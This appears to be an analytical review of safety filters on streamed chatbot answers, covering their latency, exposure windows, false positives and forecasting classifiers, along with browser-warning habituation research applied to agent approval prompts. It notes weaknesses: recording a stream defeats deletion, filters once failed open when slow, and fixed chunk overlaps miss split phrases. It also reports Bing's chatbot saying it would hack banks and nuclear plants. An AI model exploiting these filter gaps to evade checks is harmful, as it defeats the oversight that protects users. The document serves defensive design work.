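In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked 234 people to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a recent situation that had upset them. For two groups, a "thinking" panel appeared for five seconds before the advice. Its one or two sentences about the chatbot's aims stressed emotional support for one group and expert knowledge for the other. A third group saw no panel. The researchers used the same instruction to generate the advice in all three groups and a separate one to generate the panel text, so the panel did not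 show how the chatbot arrived at its advice.

People who saw the emotional panel rated the chatbot's warmth at 4.71 out of 7, compared with 4.01 among people who saw no panel. The expert panel raised a combined score for understanding and trust from 62 to 72 out of 100. Neither panel significantly changed how competent the chatbot seemed or whether people wanted to use it again.

The group without a panel apparently also skipped the five-second wait, so comparisons with it mix the effect of the words with the effect of the delay. The two panel groups waited equally long, but the emotional panel scored 49 out of 100 for emotional responsiveness and the expert panel 39, so the wording mattered too. It could also backfire, as when one participant complained that the panel had led them to expect more empathetic, personal advice than the chatbot gave.

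A search of preprints found no experiment in which researchers labelled a chatbot's delay as safety checking, although one may exist elsewhere. Such an experiment would be simple to design. Three groups would wait nine seconds for the same stored answer. One would see "checking this answer for safety", another would see "thinking", and the third would see only a cursor. A fourth group would get the answer after two seconds, to show the effect of the delay itself.

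If people value a delay because they think the model is working on their answer, the safety label should lower the thoughtfulness rating, since it gives another reason for the wait. If they value the protection, trust might rise instead. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Tan and colleagues found, the experiment would need at least 170 people per group, about twice as many as in their study.

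Ratings would still measure only one kind of tolerance. The researchers could add a button that skips the check, then count how many people in the safety group press it. They could also repeat the test with a weaker classifier but the same message, to see whether the ratings or button presses change.

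## Safety filters on streamed answers

The researchers in these experiments chose their delays, but in a working product the delay depends on when the filter runs. A filter that reads the model's answer can hold it up for a fraction of a second or for twenty seconds. Developers can choose from three main arrangements.

Developers can hide the answer until the model finishes writing it. The filter then checks the full text once, and the software shows either all of it or a refusal. OpenAI Guardrails and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, two toolkits for adding filters to AI products, both work this way by default. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* recommends this approach for products where compliance is critical.

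Developers can release a streamed answer in checked chunks. The software collects a set amount of text and passes it to the filter while the model keeps generating. Each chunk appears on the screen once it passes, but if one fails, the stream stops and the reader keeps only the earlier chunks. Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure, cloud services through which developers use models, do this by default, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* and Microsoft's *Content streaming*.

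They can instead show the text immediately while a filter checks a copy of it. If the filter finds a violation, the software stops the stream and may also remove what the reader has already seen. All four companies offer this as a faster option but warn about it. OpenAI says that violating content "may briefly appear before guardrails trigger". AWS adds that Bedrock cannot mask sensitive information in this mode, presumably because the reader has already received it.

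All four companies check text before users see it, unless a developer decides otherwise. But developers can end up with parallel checking without quite intending to, because once they turn on streaming in NVIDIA's toolkit, the standard settings send text to the user first and check it afterwards. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* warns that objectionable text may already have reached the user. It also says that checking chunk by chunk "ensures partial outputs don't expose unsafe content", but this isn't true with the standard streaming settings.

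Those settings also explain the speed difference in NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output*, which gives timings for 20 requests to GPT-4o. The first token arrived after 0.55 seconds on average with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it. The wait was also much less predictable without streaming, reaching 7.4 seconds, compared with at most 0.9 seconds with it. The streamed text went out before the filter had checked it, so the test compares parallel checking with holding the whole answer and doesn't show how quickly checked text could have arrived.

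### When the first words appear

Suppose the online shop's assistant writes a 500-token answer at 25 tokens per second. The first token is ready after 0.5 seconds, and each safety check takes 0.3 seconds. The model finishes writing after 20.5 seconds whatever the filter does. The table shows when a harmless answer would reach the customer and what would happen if token 150 completed a violation that the filter recognizes.

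| Arrangement | First text | Last text | Violation at token 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer held | 20.8 s | 20.8 s | Never appears |
| 100-token chunks | 4.8 s | 20.8 s | Never appears |
| 25-token chunks | 1.8 s | 20.8 s | Never appears |
| Parallel, one check per 100 tokens | 0.5 s | 20.5 s | Appears at 6.5 s, caught at 8.8 s |

To work out other cases, let F be the time to first token, r the number of tokens per second, N the length of the answer in tokens, k the length of a chunk in tokens and c the time one check takes. The first text appears at:

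- F + N/r + c if the software holds the whole answer
- F + k/r + c if it releases checked chunks
- F if it checks in parallel

Only the formula for holding contains N, so doubling the answer's length would raise the wait for a held answer to 40.8 seconds and leave the other waits unchanged. Holding also delays refusals. If the violation occurs at token 150, the customer waits 20.8 seconds to see a refusal, whereas a filter that checks 25-token chunks stops the answer after 6.8 seconds.

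Smaller chunks need more checks, 20 instead of 5 in this example. The extra checks add little delay if the model keeps writing during each check and the filter finishes one chunk before the next is ready (c ≤ k/r). Here a 25-token chunk takes 1 second to write and 0.3 seconds to check, so only the final check delays the end of the answer. If the model paused for every check, the 20 checks would add 6 seconds.

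In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the same difference for a filter that reads answers sentence by sentence. Their average answer had 16 chunks of about 10 tokens, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds in total, while letting it keep writing during the checks added 36. At 320 tokens per second, the model wrote faster than the filter could check, and the added delay rose to about 100 milliseconds. These figures come from replaying stored answers in a simulation, so they leave out delays from networks and busy servers.

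In the shop example, the wait before the first words differs by 1.3 seconds between 25-token chunks and parallel checking. In NVIDIA's comparison, checking text before display adds several seconds, mostly because the system waits for the whole answer.

### The exposure window

With parallel checking, a violation stays on the screen until the filter catches it. In the example, the violation appears at token 150, at 6.5 seconds. The filter waits for the chunk to fill at token 200, at 8.5 seconds, and finishes reading it at 8.8 seconds. The violation is visible for 2.3 seconds, during which the model adds another 57 tokens.

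If the violation is complete at token v and its chunk ends at token K, the window lasts (K − v)/r + c seconds. With 100-token chunks, it ranges from 0.3 seconds, when the violation is completed at the end of a chunk, to about 4.3 seconds, when it is completed at the start. With 25-token chunks, the longest window is about 1.3 seconds, but the window can't be shorter than the check at any chunk size.

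Microsoft promises that the filter will flag a violation within about 1,000 characters, which is roughly 250 tokens, or 10 seconds of text at 25 tokens per second. In a sample from its documentation, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", the model starts to write them out, and the filter then flags 991 characters as protected material. Microsoft recommends this mode for internal tools and creative writing assistants, and advises developers to remove flagged text already on the screen. For customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, it recommends sending text in checked chunks.

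Removing the violating text matters more than the length of the window might suggest. Adults read roughly 4 words a second, which is a little over 5 tokens. A customer who reads the shop's answer in order would reach the violation at token 150 after about 28 seconds, long after the filter had caught it. This customer would still read the violation if the software stopped the stream without removing the text.

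However, the reader reaches violations near the start before the first check is done. The same customer has read about 17 words by 4.8 seconds, when the first 100-token check finishes. A developer could protect this reader by holding the first 25 tokens until a check clears them, then checking the rest in parallel and removing anything the filter flags. That wouldn't stop someone trying to get dangerous instructions out of a model, who can record the stream as it arrives and keep the text after the filter removes it from the screen. To guard against deliberate misuse, the filter has to finish before the text leaves the company's servers.

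Microsoft first offered its parallel mode as a preview for approved customers, and now lets all customers turn it on. It introduced the mode as a latency improvement, which users would notice. According to an older version of Microsoft's documentation, *Content filtering*, requests still went through unfiltered if the filter was down or too slow. The user would have seen an ordinary answer, and the developer could find out only by looking for an error message in the data.

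### Reading speed and paced streaming

After the first chunk, checking text before displaying it usually doesn't make the reader wait. At 25 tokens per second, the shop's assistant writes about 19 words a second, nearly five times as fast as the customer reads. The customer takes 4.7 seconds to read a 25-token chunk, and a new one arrives every second, so several more are ready by the time the customer finishes the first.

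The filter could therefore be slower without interrupting the customer's reading. If each check took 4 seconds and the filter could process only one chunk at a time, the first chunk would appear after 5.5 seconds instead of 1.8, but later chunks would still arrive faster than the customer could read them. This would not hold if the model wrote fewer than about 5 tokens per second, or if the customer skimmed.

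Xiao and Yang (2025), in *Streaming, Fast and Slow*, measured how fast people want streamed text to appear. They showed 100 people a bedtime story and a passage about economics, and let them adjust the speed of each until it felt comfortable. Using the answers they kept, from 79 people, they estimated that 99 percent of readers would be comfortable with 21.2 words a second for the story and 12.0 for the economics passage. The shop's 19 words a second would be fast enough for nearly everyone.

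The gap between the two passages is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Xiao and Yang excluded anyone who chose a faster speed for the economics passage than for the story. They assumed these people weren't paying attention, but some may have found the story tedious or already known the economics. The exclusion matters less for judging whether the model outpaces its readers.

Xiao and Yang wanted to save computing power by slowing down text that people read slowly anyway. In a second study, 200 people each set comfortable speeds for six of ten passages. When every passage appeared at the same speed, satisfying 95 percent of readers required an average of 13.2 words a second. When the software adjusted the speed using a language model's estimate of each passage's difficulty, it required 11.0 words a second, a saving of 16.8 percent. At a target of 65 percent of readers, the saving shrank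 to about 3 percent.

Xiao and Yang calculated "satisfaction" by counting a reader as satisfied if the text would have appeared at least as fast as the speed that reader had chosen. Nobody used the finished system and rated it, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice or mind the changes of pace.

Pacing could also give a safety filter more time. Suppose the shop's software shows the first checked chunk at 1.8 seconds and then displays 12 words (16 tokens) a second while the model writes 25 tokens a second. Ten seconds later, the model is about 120 tokens ahead of the screen. The filter can then read longer passages before anyone sees them, and the text still flows smoothly. But Xiao and Yang's savings also depend on slowing the model down, which would use up most of this lead. A developer would have to decide how to divide the spare time between checking and saving money.

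Answers from OpenAI models hosted on Azure can arrive slowly and in big chunks. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a page in the documentation for the AI application toolkit AI SDK, reports that some users solved this problem by switching to Microsoft's parallel filter. The page also suggests smoothStream, a function that evens out how the text appears. Either remedy would stop the text arriving in bursts, but smoothing leaves the filter's check before the text is displayed, while the parallel filter moves it afterward. A user who preferred the result could not tell which remedy the developer had chosen.

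### Judging an unfinished answer

A filter that reads an answer in chunks has to decide whether to stop it before the rest arrives. This is a problem even for a simple list of forbidden words. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, gives the example of a filter that looks for the word "cat". It finds a match when the text so far ends in "cat", but the next letter may turn the word into "cats", which is not on the list. Frost's own filter doesn't wait for the next letter, so it can stop an answer that it would have allowed one letter later.

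Streaming filters have more trouble with meaning than with spelling. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *FreoStream* that a filter may stop an answer at the word "overdose" even though the sentence is about preventing one. They tested filters on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The small version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, an open filter from the developers of the Qwen models, caused wrongful refusals on 28.4 percent of these requests, and the larger version on 11.4 percent. A small filter from the same family that read finished answers caused them on 17.1 percent.

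The small filter's false positive rate was 28.4 percent when it read partial text as it streamed, compared with 17.1 percent when it read finished answers. Some of the difference may come from the streaming version being stricter, and not from the missing context. It let through 17 percent of disguised harmful requests, while the version that read finished answers let through 30 percent. All of these rates would be far lower in ordinary use, because the test consisted of requests chosen to confuse filters.

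Wang and colleagues reduced wrongful refusals by adding a second check. When the streaming filter flags a token, another version of the model predicts the rest of the answer, reasons about the whole and classifies it as safe or unsafe. The system stops the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe". The wrongful refusal rate was 7.2 percent with the second check and 28.7 percent without it. The check hardly affected how many attacks succeeded. However, the model keeps writing during the second check, so the exposure window gets longer if the software also keeps displaying the text.

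Repeated checks also produce more false positives. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the harmless passages it checks. If it checks each answer once, after the answer is finished, it stops 0.5 percent of harmless answers. If errors were independent, it would stop 2.5 percent with 5 checks per answer and 9.5 percent with 20. Errors within one answer tend to be correlated, so the real increase would be smaller.

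A developer might avoid this by using fewer, longer chunks, but the first text then appears later. NVIDIA recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, and says that 128-token chunks are faster but may miss violations that straddle two chunks. Its toolkit gives the filter the last 50 tokens of earlier text with each new chunk to catch some of these. Frost shows that no fixed overlap is enough for every pattern, because the opening and closing words of a forbidden phrase can always be further apart than the overlap. Rereading the whole answer so far at every check avoids this gap, but with 25-token chunks the filter would read 5,250 tokens to check a 500-token answer.

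Training a filter on unfinished answers helps it catch more unsafe answers early. Yu and colleagues trained one version of their filter only on complete conversations and another on both complete and partial ones. On one public test set, the first version caught 61 percent of unsafe answers within two sentences, and the second caught 89 percent. Across five test sets, the final filter caught 90.5 percent within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4 percent of safe answers at some point. The false positive rate ranged from 4.5 percent on one set to 15.2 percent on another, so a developer couldn't assume the average would hold for a particular product.

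### Detecting a violation or forecasting one

Most streaming filters try to detect the moment when an answer becomes unsafe. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) introduces StreamGuard, a filter trained to forecast whether an answer will become unsafe. In the paper's example, an answer begins "To build a bomb, first you must". A detector may classify this text as safe because nothing dangerous has appeared yet, but a forecaster gives it a high risk score because the likely continuations are harmful.

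To train StreamGuard to do this, the researchers took the opening of an answer and had four language models continue it, four times each. An existing safety filter scored each of the 16 complete answers from 0 to 1, and StreamGuard learned to predict the average. If 12 of the answers scored 1 and the other 4 scored 0, the target would be 0.75. In use, StreamGuard estimates the risk from the text so far in less than 10 milliseconds, without generating continuations.

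Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which detects violations, on 813 unsafe answers. StreamGuard intervened on time in 92.6 percent of them, late in 2.5 percent, and not at all in 4.9 percent (about 40 answers). Qwen3Guard-Stream intervened on time in 89.9 percent, late in 2.2 percent, and not at all in 7.9 percent (about 64 answers).

The test set marks the sentence in which each answer becomes unsafe, and an intervention counts as on time if it comes by the end of that sentence. With parallel checking, the user could have seen the whole sentence even when the intervention is on time. Late interventions were about equally common for both filters, so most of StreamGuard's advantage comes from recognizing harmful answers that the other filter never flagged. The results don't establish that it spares users much exposure by acting earlier.

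In 91 percent of the test answers, the unsafe sentence came first. Developers can therefore learn little from the comparison about long answers that start harmlessly and turn dangerous later, where forecasting should help most. The comparison does suggest that the opening of an answer needs the most caution, and a product that shows text immediately exposes its users at that point.

Forecasting did not increase the false positive rate in this test, as each filter wrongly flagged about 4.5 percent of harmless answers that resemble harmful ones. When Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard on the riskiest continuation instead of the average, on-time interventions rose to 95.1 percent, but false positives rose to 6.8 percent. Developers therefore have to choose between more on-time interventions and fewer false positives.

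A forecast is also harder to dispute than a detection, which a reviewer can check by looking for the offending words. If a forecaster stops an answer after a harmless half-sentence, the only way to find out whether harmful text would have followed is to let the model continue. Users are likely to find such a stop arbitrary.

### Answers that stop partway

Anthropic runs streaming classifiers on its Claude models, and developers who use its service cannot switch them off. When a classifier intervenes, the stream ends with a refusal code, and the application may already have received part of an answer. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, the code came without a message, so developers had to write their own explanation. According to the current version of *Handle streaming refusals*, the code comes with a category and a short reason, such as that the request could enable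 cyber harm.

The user sees this reason only if the developer passes it on. Otherwise the user sees only an answer that breaks off in the middle, and may mistake the safety check for a lost connection or a bug. Developers can also overlook these stops. Anthropic warns that the refusal arrives as a successful response, so software that counts only errors will not record it.

A refusal can also disrupt the rest of the conversation. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the message that led to the refusal, or to clear the conversation, because continuing with it unchanged leads to more refusals. A customer who has spent ten minutes describing a problem with a parcel might have to start again after one false positive. Developers can instead set up a fallback to another model.

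### Answers withdrawn after display

Some chatbots have deleted text that users were already reading. In February 2023, the journalist Kevin Roose asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot about its "shadow self". According to BigDATAwire (2023), the chatbot replied that it would hack banks and nuclear plants, and the text then quickly disappeared. This happened again in the same conversation, but Roose had read enough of the text to write about it.

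DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, has repeatedly deleted answers on political subjects after starting to display them. Fortune (2025) reported that its app began to describe the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, then deleted the answer and offered to talk about something else. When the German broadcaster DW asked about Taiwan, the chatbot gave an answer about its legal status, then removed it seconds later. In August 2025, the American advocacy group MRC Free Speech America asked about a recent protest in China and received a long answer that then disappeared. The group says in *CCP Censors AI Chabot DeepSeek* (2025) that its researchers captured the text before the chatbot deleted it.

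These deletions look like the work of a parallel check, although the reports don't document how either company's filter operates. Political censorship has a different purpose from safety filtering, but a safety filter that deleted text after displaying it would look the same to a user. Users don't see a parallel check working until it deletes something, and the deletion then draws attention to both the filter and the deleted words. The reports describe what a few testers saw and did not measure whether ordinary users lost trust or stopped using the product.

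Deleting text also doesn't undo its effect on the reader. People often keep relying on information after learning that it was wrong, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. They read early on that a closet had contained paint and gas cylinders, and later read a correction that the closet had been empty. Many participants still used the paint and gas to explain the fire, even when they remembered the correction. They did so less when the reports gave another cause.

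The participants in that experiment received a correction, but a chatbot that replaces its answer with a suggestion to change the subject doesn't tell the reader whether the deleted text was false, dangerous or merely forbidden. If the shop's assistant shows a wrong refund deadline and then withdraws it, the customer may well remember the date. By analogy with the warehouse experiment, the software should say that the date was wrong and give the right one. A correction wouldn't help with dangerous instructions, because they are harmful when they are accurate.

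## Browser security warnings and habituation

Unlike a filter that cuts off an answer, a browser warning lets the user decide whether to turn back or continue. It interrupts them on the way to a website and describes a possible danger. Continuing amounts to switching the safeguard off for one visit, so researchers can measure tolerance by counting how often people do it. The click-through rate is the share of warnings that people override, and adherence is the share after which they turn back.

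Malware warnings concern sites that try to infect the visitor's computer. Phishing warnings concern sites that imitate a trusted company to steal passwords. Certificate warnings (or SSL warnings) appear when the browser cannot confirm that an encrypted connection leads to the right website. Someone may be intercepting the traffic, or the site's owner may have forgotten to renew a certificate, and the browser usually can't tell which.

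### Phishing warnings that interrupt

Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, tested phishing warnings on 60 people who thought the study was about online shopping. Participants bought paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from eBay with their own cards, then checked their email for confirmation. They also received a fake message that threatened to cancel the order unless they followed a link. The link led to a copy of the shop's login page, and participants' browsers responded to it in different ways.

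| Warning | Participants | Entered details on a fake site |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, interrupting | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, interrupting | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive pop-up | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

The passive pop-up had no measurable benefit. It took up to five seconds to appear, and typing dismissed it. Two of the ten people in that group dismissed it by typing on both fake sites and never knew that the browser had warned them.

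Half of the participants shown Internet Explorer's interrupting warning said they had seen it before, compared with a fifth of those shown Firefox's. Internet Explorer used a similar page for expired certificates, and some participants had learned to dismiss that page at work. One said, "Oh, I always ignore those." Across the groups, people who recognized a warning were less likely to read it fully and more likely to ignore it.

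Participants used the browser they already had, so Firefox users may have been more cautious to begin with. The comparison between interrupting and passive warnings is more reliable because both groups used Internet Explorer.

Some people were protected without understanding why. Two Internet Explorer users closed the warning and clicked the email link again four or five times before concluding the website was broken. About a third of those who heeded a warning still believed the shop would cancel their order.

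### Certificate warnings in the laboratory and in daily use

Certificate warnings did worse in the laboratory. In *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine and colleagues surveyed 409 people, and fewer than half said they would continue past a certificate warning. The researchers then watched 100 people look up information online. When the warning appeared on their bank's website, 90 percent of Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7 users clicked through, and 55 percent of Firefox 3 users did. On a university library's website, the rates were 95 percent for Firefox 2, 100 percent for Internet Explorer 7 and 60 percent for Firefox 3. Lorrie Cranor, who worked on both this study and Egelman's, told SC Magazine that warnings "are not an effective way of addressing computer security".

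People may have clicked through the warnings partly because they were in a laboratory. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment, more than 40 percent of their participants said the setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, avoided this problem by recording what people did in their own browsers. Their data covered 25.4 million warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share usage data. With one exception, click-through rates were much lower than the laboratory studies had suggested.

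| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Dismissing a certificate warning took one click in Chrome and three in Firefox. Akhawe and Felt doubt that this explains the gap in override rates, because Chrome users also overrode malware warnings more often, even though doing so took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox. Of the people who made the first two clicks on Firefox's certificate warning, 84 percent also made the third, which suggests that most users decide once whether to proceed and then click as many times as necessary.

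Part of the gap comes from how the browsers handled repeat visits. Firefox remembered an exception by default, while Chrome warned again every time. Suppose someone turns back from one faulty site but visits another nine times. In Firefox, this person sees two warnings and overrides one, a rate of 50 percent. In Chrome, they see ten and override nine, a rate of 90 percent. Chrome also didn't let users override warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this restriction could account for up to 15 of the 37 points if users would always have turned back from these sites. The Firefox figure is less certain than Chrome's because it comes from about 11,000 warnings, all shown to users of pre-release versions.

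Nearly half of the Chrome users who clicked through a certificate warning did so within 1.5 seconds, while a similar share of those who turned back decided within 3.5 seconds. Users were also quickest with the most common error, an issuer the browser didn't trust, and overrode 82 percent of those warnings, compared with 57 percent for expired certificates, which were less common. Akhawe and Felt read this as a sign of warning fatigue. But users may also have seen the most common error repeatedly on sites they knew to be harmless, in which case clicking through quickly was not a mistake.

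### A redesign that worked without being understood

After these results, Google redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, as Felt, Ainslie and colleagues describe in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015). They wanted users to understand the threat or, failing that, to turn back. They replaced a paragraph about certificates and operating systems with the title "Your connection is not private" and one plain sentence about attackers who might steal information. They made the button for turning back bright blue and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". They call this opinionated design, meaning that the page's appearance recommends one choice.

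To separate the effect of the words from that of the layout, the researchers randomly assigned users of pre-release Chrome to different versions of the warning, with more than 4,000 warnings for each. Adherence was 30.9 percent with the old warning and 32.1 percent with the new text in the old layout, a difference that could be due to chance. With both the new text and the new layout, it was 58.3 percent. A version with a yellow background, which the researchers had expected to do better, reached 53.3 percent.

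Google then released the grey version to everyone. Adherence rose from 37 percent in the last month of the old warning to 62 percent, and was still 61 percent several months later. The design's novelty therefore can't explain much of the gain.

Users understood the new warning little better than the old one. In a separate survey with 7,537 responses, the researchers asked what might happen if someone ignored the warning while checking email. Respondents could choose between malware on their computer and the correct answer, a hacker reading their messages. The new text raised the share of correct answers from 37.7 to 49.2 percent, about what guessing would produce. Most respondents also thought that ignoring a warning on one website would expose everything the survey listed, including documents on their own computer.

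Higher adherence does not necessarily mean better protection, because the researchers couldn't tell real attacks from false alarms. Felt's slides for a talk, also called *Improving SSL warnings*, list everyday causes of certificate errors, including a computer clock set to the wrong time, antivirus software and the login page of a public wireless network. Some of the additional people who turned back were avoiding harmless sites. Others may have missed the hidden link or switched browsers. Felt and colleagues could not measure this, but they found no complaints from people unable to find the link.

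### Habituation in the brain and on the phone

Researchers at Brigham Young University looked for habituation in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity, while people viewed pictures of warnings. According to an abstract that Schneier (2015) quotes in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped dramatically after only the second exposure. In an earlier scanning study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues saw a similar decline for pictures of ordinary software, though a steeper one for warnings. They concluded that habituation comes from how the brain works, not from laziness or carelessness.

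A drop in brain activity when people see a warning again doesn't prove that they will ignore the warning, because the brain may need less effort to recognize a familiar picture. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues therefore combined a brain-scanning experiment with a test of behaviour in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018).

For the scans, 15 people viewed 40 different warnings, each four times a day for five days. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half were polymorphic, meaning their appearance changed, for example through a red background, a symbol or a small movement. Eye tracking showed that people's gaze settled on about 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. Attention fell more slowly for the polymorphic warnings.

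In the behavioural experiment, 102 students used their own Android phones to install and rank three apps each weekday for three weeks. The researchers had built the app store but told participants that an unrelated company ran it. Before each installation, a warning screen listed the permissions the app requested. Participants had instructions to reject any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card or selling their browsing data, and had passed a quiz on them. More than a third of the warnings included a dangerous permission.

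Both groups rejected 87 percent of the dangerous apps at the start. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55 percent, while those whose warnings changed appearance rejected 76 percent. Changing the design cut the decline from 32 percentage points to 11.

In the paper's statistical model, each extra warning lowered the odds of rejecting a dangerous app by about 2.7 percent with the fixed design and 1.2 percent with the changing one. Participants saw an average of 71 warnings. Over that many warnings, the predicted rejection rate for a typical person in the fixed group falls from 89 percent to 54 percent.

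No participant suffered harm from a dangerous app, so they may have concluded that the warnings didn't matter. But this was true of both groups, so it can't explain why the changing warnings stayed more effective. The evidence for recovery after a day's rest is weaker here than in the eye-tracking data. The effect is significant at the usual threshold only in the one-sided test the researchers used, and would narrowly miss it in a two-sided test.

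People can become habituated to a warning they have never seen. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment in which frequent notifications unrelated to security made people pay less attention to a single security warning and heed it less often. The effect depended on how similar the notifications and the warning looked, and the researchers attribute it to this similarity rather than to tiredness. In a 2025 paper with the same main title, Vance and colleagues report two field experiments and a brain-imaging study in which warnings were less affected if they looked different from notifications or required a different kind of response. This fits Egelman's finding that people confused a phishing warning with a familiar page about certificates.

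### When ignoring advice is rational

Habituation explains how people stop paying attention to warnings, but Herley thinks they may also have good reason to. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) argues that users reject security advice because the effort of following it outweighs the harm it prevents. Everyone has to make that effort every day, while only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit from it.

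He gives the example of an attack that hits 1 percent of users each year and takes 10 hours of each victim's time. That averages 6 minutes per user a year, or 0.98 seconds a day. A precaution that takes each user longer than this wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly. In general, advice is worthwhile only if the burden of following it is less than Δp × H, where Δp is the reduction in a user's chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm to each victim.

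Herley applied the same reasoning to phishing. He put direct losses in the United States at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. If each of them spent a minute a day inspecting web addresses, the time would be worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage, about 265 times the direct losses. Banks also refunded most victims, so users had even less to gain.

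He was harshest about certificate warnings, and could find no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm. Phishing sites almost never triggered them, because attackers would rather do without a certificate than risk a warning.

This last point also counts in the warnings' favour, because if attackers avoid a method that would trigger a warning, the warning has prevented some attacks, though users don't see the benefit. Herley accepts that browsers can't do without certificates. His averages also hide differences between people. Felt and colleagues note that certificate warnings appeared during an alleged attack on Facebook users in Syria, where interception could lead to prison. For a dissident, H is far larger than a few hours of paperwork, so a rule that suits the average user could be disastrous.

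### A warning that is wrong 99 times in 100

When attacks are rare, a browser check that is right about nearly every website can still produce warnings that are almost always wrong. Suppose a browser checks 100,000 visits, 10 of which are under attack. If it catches all 10 but also flags 1 percent of the harmless visits, users see about 1,010 warnings, of which only 10 are real.

Suppose that 1 in 101 warnings is real, that a user who turns back from a harmless site loses 10 minutes getting the information elsewhere, and that a user who falls victim to an attack loses 5 hours. Ignoring a warning would then lose the user an average of 300 ÷ 101, or about 3 minutes, compared with about 10 minutes for heeding it.

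Most people wouldn't do this calculation, but they would learn the same lesson from experience. Someone who sees one warning a month and dismisses every one has a 61 percent chance of going 50 warnings, or more than four years, without encountering a real attack. Even a real attack might not change the habit, because people may never find out that their messages were intercepted.

Now suppose the browser's engineers cut the false positive rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent without changing the warning's wording or colours. There are about 100 false alarms and the same 10 real attacks, so one warning in 11 is real. Ignoring a warning now loses the user 27 minutes on average, so the user is better off turning back.

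The field data broadly match this reasoning. According to Akhawe and Felt, nearly all malware and phishing warnings were correct, and people heeded most of them. Certificate warnings were false alarms far more often, and people overrode them more often in both browsers.

Google has since tested how many warnings a change would produce before releasing it. In 2025 Google announced that from October 2026 Chrome would by default ask permission before a user's first visit to any public site without HTTPS, which encrypts web connections. In a trial beforehand, Google found that the median user would see fewer than one of these warnings a week, and 95 percent fewer than three. Android Authority's *Say goodbye to unsafe websites as Chrome makes key decision* (2025) adds that Chrome warns only about sites the user has never or rarely visited, which avoids the repeated warnings of 2013.

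### Careless users or poor design

Weighing effort against benefit can't explain everything, however. Felt and colleagues assigned warnings at random, so the groups faced about the same mix of attacks and false alarms. Adherence still rose from 31 to 58 percent with the design that hid the link to continue. The extra click takes only a second or two, so Herley's theory probably can't explain the rise by the added effort. More likely, many users had no firm view of the risk and followed the recommendation on the page.

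The same result suggests that users do care somewhat about security, since a person who ignores one version of a warning may heed another. Akhawe and Felt also found signs of deliberate choice among people who clicked through. When Firefox users opened the dialog for adding an exception, they unticked the box that would have made the exception permanent about a fifth of the time. Technical knowledge did not make people more likely to heed warnings, since Linux users overrode Firefox's phishing warning 35 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for Windows users. The Linux users may have been overconfident, or better at spotting false alarms.

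Both arguments are partly right. A designer can get more people to heed a warning without making it more accurate, but if most warnings are false, this mainly keeps people away from harmless sites. Reducing false alarms helps users whether or not they read the warning.

### From browser warnings to approval prompts

Users of an AI agent that asks before it acts are in a similar position. The online shop's assistant might ask for approval to look up order 123, then to open the courier's tracking page, then to cancel the order. If all three requests appear in the same kind of box, customers used to approving harmless lookups may approve the cancellation out of habit. A distinct design for actions that are hard to undo should help, as long as it is used rarely.

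Frequent prompts are likely to be a bigger problem for agents than for browsers. Vance's participants saw about five warnings a day. A coding agent that asked for approval every three minutes would reach their three-week total of 71 in about three and a half hours, without a night's rest. Attention might not fall at the same rate, since people supervising their own work have more at stake than students ranking apps, but these studies provide no evidence that it would stay constant.

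False alarms may also be more common with approval prompts than with browser warnings. A browser shows a malware warning because a particular site is on a list of dangerous ones, but an approval prompt often appears because the action is of a certain type, such as deleting files, whether or not anything is wrong with it. If one deletion in a thousand is a mistake, the user approves 999 harmless deletions for every one they should refuse.

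Chrome's most successful technique, highlighting the button for turning back, is harder to copy. It suited browser warnings because turning back was nearly always the safe choice. With an agent, approval is usually the right answer, and refusal can also do harm, for example when the agent has cancelled one flight and needs permission to book the replacement. A prompt that steered people toward refusal would mostly stop useful work. If the software could identify which actions were dangerous, it could block them itself, as browsers do when an attack is certain.

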